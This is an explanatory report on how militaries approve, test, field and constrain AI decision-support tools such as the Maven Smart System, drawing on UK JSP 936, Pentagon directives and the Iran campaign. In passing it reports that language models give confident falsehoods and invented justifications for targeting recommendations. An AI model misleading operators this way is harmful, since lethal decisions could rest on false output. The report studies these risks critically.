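# Conditions for deploying military AI decision tools: approval, operator training, recertification and incident records

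## What military AI decision tools do and why their use needs conditions

An AI decision-support system, or decision tool, uses AI to give a person analysis, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use these tools to plan maintenance and supply, sort surveillance footage, map enemy positions and propose targets. Most of the controversy concerns targeting, where people can die if someone acts on a wrong output.

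Computers have helped officers make decisions for decades. Older programs follow fixed rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Machine-learning tools instead learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can handle material for which nobody could write rules, such as drone video, but even specialists may struggle to trace how a tool reached its output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps its user, and they cite cases where it seemed to do the opposite.

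Some tools only describe a situation by filtering and flagging information. Others forecast events, such as an enemy troop movement, or recommend an action. Newer platforms also carry out some of the steps that follow a decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes software that connects directly to other military systems. Once a human approves a target, the software sends the target data and fire orders to an artillery unit.

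An autonomous weapon has no such approval step. Once someone activates it, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, call the risk from such a weapon direct, since a false identification can lead straight to an attack. The risk from a decision tool is indirect because harm follows only if a person acts on the false identification. Autonomous weapons also operate only during the mission, whereas decision tools are used in several phases of targeting, including drawing up target lists beforehand. In practice, if a person approves every recommendation without examining it, a decision tool becomes close to an autonomous weapon.

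Military AI decision tools have nonetheless received little policy attention because a person remains involved. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, attributes this to a mistaken presumption that the tools preserve human judgment because they shape the use of force but do not carry it out. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these tools.

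### From sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main platform for combining data, finding targets and managing strikes. The best public account of how a target passes through such software is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which Matt Mande and Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, using demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents. Suppose the target is a truck-mounted missile launcher.

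Drones, satellites, radars and signal intercepts feed the platform. The Maven deployment at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Even so, the incoming data are incomplete and can mislead. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that some adversaries hide and deceive better than others, friendly units with poor communications may send inaccurate data about their own position, and a single busy sensor can send so much data that people and software give it too much weight.

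A computer-vision model then scans the video and draws a yellow box around what it has classified as a launcher, which may actually be a water tanker. If the terrain or vehicles differ from those in its training images, its error rate can rise with no sign on the screen. Maven lets an analyst check the label quickly, but the value of that check depends on what other information the analyst has.

Data fusion puts the detection on a shared map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. An independent second source may show that the detected vehicle is a tanker, but an outdated record, or two reports that trace back to the same sensor, may make the misidentification look confirmed.

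Once a target is on the map, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, and the user compares their time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking can be sound even when the target is wrong, because a good match between weapon and target doesn't show what the target is.

A person then decides whether to approve the strike. If they do, the order goes out through the same interface, and surveillance feeds show the effect. The approver sees a labelled object and a ranked list, but may no longer see the doubts from earlier steps. IAPS's main objection is that the software structures the choices in this way before the human enters. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes the problem worse. A damage assessment that relies on the feeds behind the original error may also repeat that error.

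### Narrow tools and language models

Much of this path relies on narrow tools, each of which does one measurable job. Testers can run a launcher detector on labelled images, for example, and count its misses and false alarms. Large language models, which are trained on broad collections of text and code, respond to almost anything a user types. CSIS found that in Maven they answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

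Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of system often do not apply to another. Facial recognition of the kind that the company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine raises concerns about false matches and ethnic bias. A tool from the company Primer translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. It does not analyse faces, but it could flag a harmless local expression as suspect if its training data lacked the dialect. Israel's Lavender system scores individuals from phone and social media data, while Israel's Gospel system looks for buildings, tunnels and other structures, so evidence about Lavender's accuracy does not show how accurate Gospel is.

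Detectors and language models differ even more. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models produce confident falsehoods and made-up justifications for their recommendations, which can lead users to accept bad advice. They cite research from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so the frequency of such errors will have changed. This warning doesn't apply to image detectors, which don't write justifications. Likewise, a detector's low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a chatbot's summary of an intelligence file is accurate.

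A tool's risk also depends on what it is used for, not just on the type of model. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER application uses a language model mainly to find passages in the department's own policy documents, and Wood and colleagues think this narrow use raises few concerns. Probasco and colleagues contrast tightly limited tools with the all-purpose "battle buddy" shown in some vendors' early demonstrations, which would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone. Testers can hardly validate such a wide range of tasks, and a user who talks to the software as if to a colleague will probably try it on untested ones. Maven now contains both narrow detectors and language models, so a general finding that it works would be of little use to a commander unless it specified which function was tested.

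### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when intelligence analysts could spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020. The test went rather badly, but by 2022 the platform was central to the corps' targeting. A 2024 analysis by the Georgetown center and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that about 20 people using it could match a targeting cell that drew on more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This figure has become the standard argument for such tools, but it compares exercises with a real war, and it measures staffing and output rather than whether the targets were the right ones.

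In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. On 14 May Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testified to a House subcommittee about Maven's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets", and that Maven had over 50,000 users. The strikes took 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, and CSIS puts the number in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. Users also relied heavily on language models, going through 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put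 the number of users at over 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

Mazol counted about 50,000 users in January, before the war, while Stanley testified in May to both "over 50 thousand users" and a fourfold increase. The two officials may have been counting different things, such as account holders and active users. The 13,000 figure counts targets struck in a campaign that used Maven. It does not show how many of them were first detected by AI, how many recommendations people rejected, or how many strikes were mistakes. The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. A school in Minab was among the places hit.

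### The military case

Supporters of these tools first cite the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

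Another argument for these tools is speed, because targets move and the standard American cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours. Stanley testified that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region from weeks to hours.

The claim that these tools reduce mistakes is more tentative. Software does not tire, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that people with large staffs and rigorous procedures bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. They also describe target lists in spreadsheets and slides that stop matching one another, an error that can kill civilians or friendly troops and that a shared database would remove. According to Stanley, advanced AI sifts data faster, "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", and the tools amplify human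 judgment. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a Pentagon briefing in April that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

The case that these tools save time and manpower is strong, even though most of the figures come from the Pentagon and its contractor. The claim that they improve accuracy rests on a plausible mechanism and on assertion; Stanley's testimony contains no error rates. A human in the loop is a safeguard only to the extent that they have the time and information to disagree. Hours saved on gathering data could go into checking each target more carefully or into striking more targets. Accounts of Lavender and Gospel that Israeli intelligence sources gave *+972 Magazine* suggest that priorities can quickly shift from careful checking to striking more targets. According to Probasco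 and colleagues' summary, the Israeli military used the software as an aid under extensive oversight before October 2023. Policy then changed, and one source said of the targets, "We didn't go through them one by one". On this account, the difference was in the rules for using the software, so testing the software alone would not have detected it.

### Three questions and five measures

In April 2025, Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner published a framework for commanders through Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers a tool's scope, its data, and how people and the machine interact.

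Scope concerns whether people have defined and understood what the tool is for. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might not find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. This is a context shift, which means that the conditions of use differ from those in which the tool was trained and tested.

The training data for a military AI decision tool may not support its conclusions. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of precise measurements and well-understood physics, yet their forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead. A tool that predicts uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases to learn from, and social media posts are a weak guide to what a population will do.

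The last question is what the operator and software, taken as a single system, can and cannot do in a given context. Even the wording of the output can matter. Probasco and colleagues compare a screen that shows a 90% chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second version encourages the operator to consider whether the present case is like the earlier ones.

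CSET recommends five measures in response. Commanders should set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a tool, and adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Operators should learn what the tool can and cannot do, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an exam to qualify. Units should be certified regularly, and performance data should go to specialists who can judge whether continued use is responsible. Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, modeled on existing safety officers, who spreads AI literacy, works to reduce risks and reports incidents. That officer should also document the tool's flaws and its users' mistakes so that others can avoid them.

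All five measures deliberately concern people and organisations. In the 2024 version of the argument, Probasco and colleagues called humans "the last line of defense" for compliance with the laws of war. The measures also assume that a unit already has the tool. A defence ministry or service first decides that its forces may have the tool (fielding approval). A commander then permits its use for a stated task, place and time (employment approval).

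## Deciding whether a tool may be fielded

Approval to field a tool depends on findings about its purpose, how much harm it could do, how well it performs, whether it is secure and whether its use would be lawful. The United States covers these questions in separate guidance on testing, network security and acquisition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers them in a single directive that expressly includes decision-support software, so the British process is easier to follow.

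### From intended use to a signature

The process starts with a written account of the tool's purpose and the conditions in which it will work, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the launcher detector described earlier, the account might specify daytime drone video, desert terrain, a range of altitudes and a list of vehicle types. Under JSP 936, project teams must define this context, explain it to operators and to the people who own the risk, and set performance targets for it. They can also limit the tool by place, time or function. If the tool will replace or assist people who already do the job, the team has to consider the standard those people now meet. It may then be enough to show that the new arrangement is at least as good overall.

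For tools that advise an operator, JSP 936 also recommends that the team identify what other sources of information the operator will have. An analyst with an independent radar track can dispute a detection much more easily than one who has only the detector's output.

These details let testers and commanders tell whether a proposed use falls within the tool's boundary. A phrase such as "supports targeting" is too vague to test.

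The team then rates the risk by likelihood and impact combined, and the rating determines who must approve the project. The service or other major branch that runs the project can approve minor and moderate risks, and may delegate the decision. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committees that oversee military requirements and investments. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A cheap piece of software can therefore need a minister's approval even though its budget alone would never require it. Ministry policy also singles out AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, for special attention.

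The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. For a decision tool, the main safeguard is usually a person. If assessors assume that an analyst will catch most false identifications, they may rate a targeting tool one level lower, which may allow a less senior official to approve it. Automation bias weakens this safeguard, so the rating is only as reliable as the evidence that operators catch the errors.

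#### What tests can establish

Test and evaluation should show how the tool performs inside its stated limits. The Department of Defense's guidance for government test teams, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output, a vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters that nobody can interpret one by one, and performance depends in complicated ways on the training data. Developers also change the software so often that the version under test may soon be out of date. These problems make it hard to generalise from the cases that testers ran to those they did not.

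Stronger claims of reliability require more testing. If a tool makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. They therefore need about 300 trials without an error to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials, so testing a tool on 3,000 images of desert provides little evidence of how it will perform in a forest.

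The proportion of a detector's flags that are right also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other trucks. On a test set with 100 of each, it raises 100 flags and 95 of them are right. In a district with 100 launchers and 9,900 other trucks, it flags 95 launchers and 495 other trucks, so about five flags in six are wrong. An approving official who knows only that the detector is "95% accurate" can't tell whether most of its flags will be right.

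To prevent developers from assessing their own work, JSP 936 requires them to keep separate data for training the model, for testing it during development and for verification by a different team. The verification data should include cases inside the design domain, at its edge and beyond it.

Under the Pentagon's guidebook, testing continues throughout the life of the project. Testers join while developers are still building the model, check that each requirement can feasibly be tested, and report the tool's limits early enough to influence the plan for using it. They also examine how people work with the tool, including whether users trust it too much or too little. For some components, they can add formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The result is a profile of the tool's strengths and weaknesses under known conditions, which is more useful to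 a commander than a pass mark.

The guidebook's first edition leaves one large gap by deferring the emerging problems of testing generative AI to later editions, although language models were among the most heavily used parts of Maven in the Iran campaign.

#### A proposed set of gates

After a tool is tested, someone still has to decide what counts as ready. The Pentagon has long rated new equipment on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system that has worked in real operations. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey propose five further gates.

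| Gate | What assessors ask | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the tool keep to commanders' intent, the law and the rules of engagement? | Scenarios designed to provoke forbidden recommendations | Someone must decide how much alignment is enough |
| Justified confidence | Is it reliable enough for this mission? | Error rates under varied and hostile conditions, with people in the loop | May take thousands of simulated cases |
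| Governance | Who controls changes and responds to faults? | Audits, version control, monitoring and a fallback | Can turn into box-ticking |
| Data readiness | Do the data cover the conditions of use? | Dataset statistics, known gaps, realistic test cases | Combat data are scarce and simulations imperfect |
| Human readiness | Can its users work with it properly? | Training records, exercises, simulator results | Comes late, since users need the system or a good simulator to train on |

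Browne and Bailey would approve an urgently needed tool that only partly met one of the gates, as long as leaders knew about the shortfall and had a plan to reduce the risk. Other failures would block approval, and they give the example of a model that hallucinates, or makes things up, in 10% of trials. The proposal sets few numerical thresholds, so two assessors with the same evidence could disagree about whether a tool had passed. It is also meant for software with specific tasks. An all-purpose assistant would be hard to assess because most of the gates require a stated mission to measure the tool against.

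The human readiness gate is the most useful addition for decision tools because ordinary software tests can show that a ranking algorithm works, but not whether a tired duty officer will question its top suggestion.

#### Security, law and the person who signs

Software also needs permission to run on a military network. The Pentagon calls this an authority to operate, and an official grants it after accepting the remaining cyber risk. The official relies on an account of the system's vulnerabilities and the protections against them. Britain's JSP 936 requires teams to analyse threats to the supply chain, the data and the development environment, and to tell the risk owner about any known weakness they can't remove.

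On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors (companies with the most capable general-purpose models) authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. This security clearance is not a general endorsement, and it is not evidence that any of the eight companies' models can tell a launcher from a water tanker.

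JSP 936 requires project teams to seek legal advice at the outset and at any relevant later stage, and suppliers must get their own. The lawyers identify the national and international rules that apply and the controls that would keep the tool within them. Few of these rules are specific to AI. ABC17 News reported in May 2026 that US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Lawyers therefore have to apply the general law of war to the whole procedure, including the people involved. For example, whether a unit may lawfully use a tool that only suggests targets may depend on whether the unit verifies each one.

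Finally, a named official accepts the remaining risk and becomes answerable for the decision. In the British system, the ministry must still act after approval if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, by halting the deployment safely until it can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must also be taken out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

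### Directive 3000.09 and the limits of "weapon system"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons and approve them before formal development and again before fielding. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in January 2023.

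Decision tools are not subject to this review because the directive regulates weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems". Suppose software labels a truck as a launcher, ranks it first on a list and recommends an aircraft, and the pilot then fires a homing missile. The directive may cover the missile as a semi-autonomous weapon, but it does not cover the decision tool, even though the most important mistake may have occurred in the software.

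A Pentagon official told NOTUS for its June 2026 news report, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This establishes who is answerable if a strike goes wrong, but not how much testing a targeting tool needs before an official approves it.

The boundary has also become harder to draw now that platforms can send an approved target and a fire order straight to an artillery unit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system and changing the definition to match. That would bring platforms like Maven much closer to senior review. But the software changes far more often than a missile does, so officials would have to decide which updates needed a new review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,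 prefers to update the existing definitions.

President Trump gave the Pentagon a reason to reconsider the directive's scope in June 2026, when he ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order's broad reference to "the deliberate adoption of AI systems" leaves room for a wider scope but does not require the Pentagon to include decision tools. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the department how the new version would prevent friendly fire involving targeting recommendations as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

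The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, or whether any new text covers decision tools, which the 2023 version does not cover.

### How US policy turned towards speed

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster under common safeguards. A companion framework banned some uses. For others, which it classed as high-impact, it set minimum practices that included risk assessment, realistic testing, operator training and continued monitoring. Like the British approach, it placed heavier duties on riskier uses.

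The Trump administration came to see much of this approval system as an obstacle. It issued an executive order on faster acquisition in April 2025 and an AI Action Plan in July. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, which requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring.

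"Non-statutory" rules are those the Pentagon made for itself, as opposed to acts of Congress, and they make up much of the approval process. The strategy counts security authorisations and test and evaluation among the possible blockers. A programme manager who once had to finish a test before fielding a tool can now ask whether the test is necessary. Sometimes it won't be, because an old requirement that suits a ship or a radio may make little sense for a document-search tool. The danger is that officials will waive a test because it takes time, even though that time is spent finding out whether the software works.

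On 5 June 2026 the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The new memorandum still provides for testing. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the adoption pillar requires them to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay".

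Several of its deadlines relate to fielding. The 90-day tasks included the new Directive 3000.09, a governance policy for AI in national security systems (with links to civilian guidance), a classified annex, and a plan for secure computing that would provide for an AI test range. By 3 October, 120 days after the signing, agencies were to speed up procurement, draft baseline security practices, submit standard methods for testing and evaluation, and develop a training curriculum. It is unclear how many of these deadlines they met, and some of the results may never be public, because the annex is classified and White House officials review the test methods before any publication.

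The 30-day rule dates from January, but the standard test methods were not due until October. For at least nine months, offices were under orders to adopt new models quickly before the government had agreed on a common way to test them.

#### What Congress has required

Congress can impose requirements that the Barrier Removal Board has no power to waive. It usually does this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its use of AI. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior officials are to make policy on evaluation and other matters. The department must therefore write new rules while it removes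 others under its own strategy.

The drafts for fiscal 2027 came closer to covering decision tools. A House text would make the Pentagon establish or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported in June that this includes systems for developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks. The text would therefore cover almost everything Maven does from sensor to strike, and fill the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves. But requiring guidelines does not determine their content, so the Pentagon could comply with weak ones.

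The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill on 10 June. It stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would write some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so that they could not be waived. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

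The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, traces the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to Directive 3000.09. The Senate draft would extend this requirement from the design of weapons to the planning of attacks. NOTUS points out that the draft does not define what such judgment would involve. An officer who approves a target after ten seconds could claim to have exercised judgment, as could one who takes an hour. Both drafts were committee texts, and the final act may differ from them.

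### Is delay the greater risk?

Hegseth argued in the January strategy that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding imperfect systems. NSPM-11 makes a similar case, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept advanced technology from troops while competitors deployed AI with little regard for human oversight.

If a tool is not fielded, the old method stays in use, and it makes mistakes too. If analysts keep target lists in spreadsheets that no longer match, each month spent testing a shared database is another month in which someone may carry out a strike using the wrong list. A fair approval process has to compare the new tool with current practice, as JSP 936 does, since no tool could be perfect. Delay is also a disadvantage when an adversary is improving. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be outdated within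 six months. By the time a slow process approves a model, it may be one that nobody would still choose.

The need for speed is a weaker argument for skipping tests. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) accepts that the Pentagon must field AI faster than it ever has, but traces part of the delay to uncertainty about requirements, testing and acquisition. If so, clear methods that programme managers could plan around would save time as well as reduce risk. Under the framework, teams prepare for assurance, establish it before fielding and maintain it during operations. Some checks can wait until operations, but the basic error rate of a tool that proposes targets should be measured before fielding, since the first mistake may be fatal.

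Kane and Chaudhry think the removal of barriers was overdue, but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to replace what it removed. The number of cleared vendors rose to eight with no matching growth in evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity. The strategy's priority projects were supposed to hold their first demonstrations by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed this deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status.

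A persuasive reason to identify a model's weaknesses before fielding it is that operators will otherwise discover them in use. Some will rely on the model too much. Others will stop trusting it after a few bad answers and work around it, in which case fielding it quickly will have produced no useful capability.

Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, to show how much reliability varies by task. Models tested on it hallucinated on 27% to 85% of short factual queries. These figures describe older models, so they are a poor guide to current error rates, but the spread is still a reason to measure each task separately instead of relying on a general benchmark score.

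NSPM-11 mandates the deployment of new models "without delay", not within a month as Kane and Chaudhry say. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy. They also criticize the memorandum for naming no office to carry out assurance and directing no money to it. It does assign work on test methods and security practices to named officials, including the defense secretary and the director of the National Security Agency. But writing a test method is a much smaller job than using it to test every new model, and their criticism is correct about that testing.

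The waiver power raises a related problem in procurement, because judging which requirements a project can safely do without takes experienced contracting and testing staff. The Pentagon has been losing acquisition staff through retirements, buyouts and job cuts. At the same time, the strategy calls for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model, which leaves more of the risk management to the government, so fewer people have more to judge. A waiver can be sound policy when it comes from an expert who understands why a test is redundant, but an overworked official who can't assess the test has to guess whether it is needed.

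The Iran campaign does not settle the dispute. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike does not prove that the Pentagon fielded its models too early, because an outdated record could also have misled a staff that used no AI. To find the error, testers would have had to examine the complete system with its real data feeds, including how it treats old records. A longer test of the language model alone would not have revealed it. A 30-day limit makes it harder to fit in a test of the complete system.

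A single time limit probably doesn't suit every tool. Thirty days may be plenty of time for a model that searches policy documents, because the user can open the passage and check it. For a model that ranks people or buildings for attack, officials need to know how it performs on the local data and with the operators who will use it, and how long that takes to establish doesn't depend on when the model was released.

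### Britain, NATO and Japan

The British rules handle this problem by varying the level of approval. JSP 936 covers object recognition in surveillance, developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics, but excludes common office tools whose output poses little risk. A supplier of a model for any of the covered uses needs more than a good accuracy score. Burges Salmon, a law firm, notes that the ministry's guidance for industry calls for model and data cards, as well as system cards that describe the risks and surroundings of the whole system.

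This is the better design for decision tools on paper, but practice may fall short of it. The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development when it came out. Teams can tailor the requirements where an application can't meet them, provided they assess and manage the added risk. Software already in service need only comply as far as possible. Outsiders also have trouble checking how teams arrive at a risk rating. According to an online companion to *JSP 936*, made with the ministry's science laboratory, the part containing the ethical risk toolkit was not available to the public in 2025. Without it, outsiders can see that a critical risk goes to the top of the ministry, but not what makes a targeting tool a critical risk when a person approves every strike.

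NATO has agreed principles for responsible military AI, including lawfulness, accountability, traceability and reliability. Each member decides which tools its own forces may field, and the principles do not create an alliance-wide approval. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in JSP 936 (November 2024) that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard. A shared standard would help most in coalitions, where one country's officers may act on another's software. For now, when British forces adopt a foreign tool, a responsible AI officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy.

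Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the equipment it researches and develops. They class projects as high or low risk and require legal, policy and technical review of the high-risk ones. This is similar to the British approach but has fewer levels. Because the guidelines address research and development, they fit a new Japanese missile or drone better than a commercial decision tool that the ministry buys ready-made.

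## A commander's conditions for use in a given operation

Once a ministry has fielded a tool, perhaps after waiving some of its own requirements, using the tool in an operation still requires a commander's employment approval. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) says commanders should be able to reverse that approval. It was written for officers who coordinate several units, along with their supplies and artillery, and who may not know how the software works.

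The approval should start with the task and the user, and it has to name both. A language model that summarises reports can help a trained intelligence officer who notices when it has missed something, but Probasco and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to give the same tool to a senior commander who lacks that background.

Place and time matter because a model learns from particular data. Software trained to gauge public mood from one dialect of Arabic may misjudge a movement whose members speak another. A model can also become outdated in the place it was built for. When the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail, and in a war the enemy changes its habits on purpose. Setting an end date on an approval makes someone check whether the old test results still apply.

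The commander also chooses the software's settings. A detector usually flags an object only when its confidence score passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms, which may suit a unit that wants warning of an attack but not one that is choosing what to bomb.

The unit's readiness is another condition. Probasco and colleagues ask whether the organisation can use the tool within its rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may use force) and whether it has written procedures tailored to the tool. Even with an excellent detector, a unit may not be ready if its night shift has never practised rejecting the detector's output.

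Finally, the commander needs criteria for continuing to use the tool. If conditions on the ground change in a way that would affect its performance, the unit should adjust how it uses the tool or stop using it.

Armed forces already work this way with weapons. Probasco and colleagues compare the proposal to commander's guidance and special instructions, which change what a unit may do with a system according to the situation. For example, air defence crews under "weapons hold" may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. A commander can change the status with a short radio message, without any change to the missile.

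The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in the text annotated by the think tank CNAS (2023), calls for testing autonomous weapons to give sufficient confidence that they will complete engagements within a time frame and area that match the intentions of their commander and operator. The directive doesn't cover decision tools, so limits on those have to come from someone else, most obviously the commander.

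### The Close-In Weapon System as a precedent

Probasco and colleagues use the example of the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System. Its best-known version, Phalanx, is a radar-guided 20mm gun that shoots at missiles seconds before they would hit a ship. The Navy built it for responses "that exceed human reaction times", according to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025). In automatic mode, the computer picks out the threat, fires and judges whether it has destroyed the target. In manual mode, Phalanx is a decision tool, because the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun.

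Probasco and colleagues write that crews enable the autonomous setting only under strict conditions and follow a well-known protocol to do so. They want similar rules for decision tools because when software seems easy to use, an organisation is tempted to use it for everything, even if it suits only extreme situations in which the commander will tolerate more risk.

In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said afterward that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

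An accident in the 1991 Gulf War showed that the worry about automatic mode was justified. USS *Jarrett* was sailing near the battleship *Missouri* with its Phalanx gun set to engage automatically. When *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired, hitting the battleship with 20mm rounds. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes the incident.

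Manual mode did not prevent the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* from shooting down an American A-6 aircraft in a 1996 exercise. The plane was towing a practice target, and the ship's radar locked on to the plane instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to National Security Journal, a review board found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's engagement envelope.

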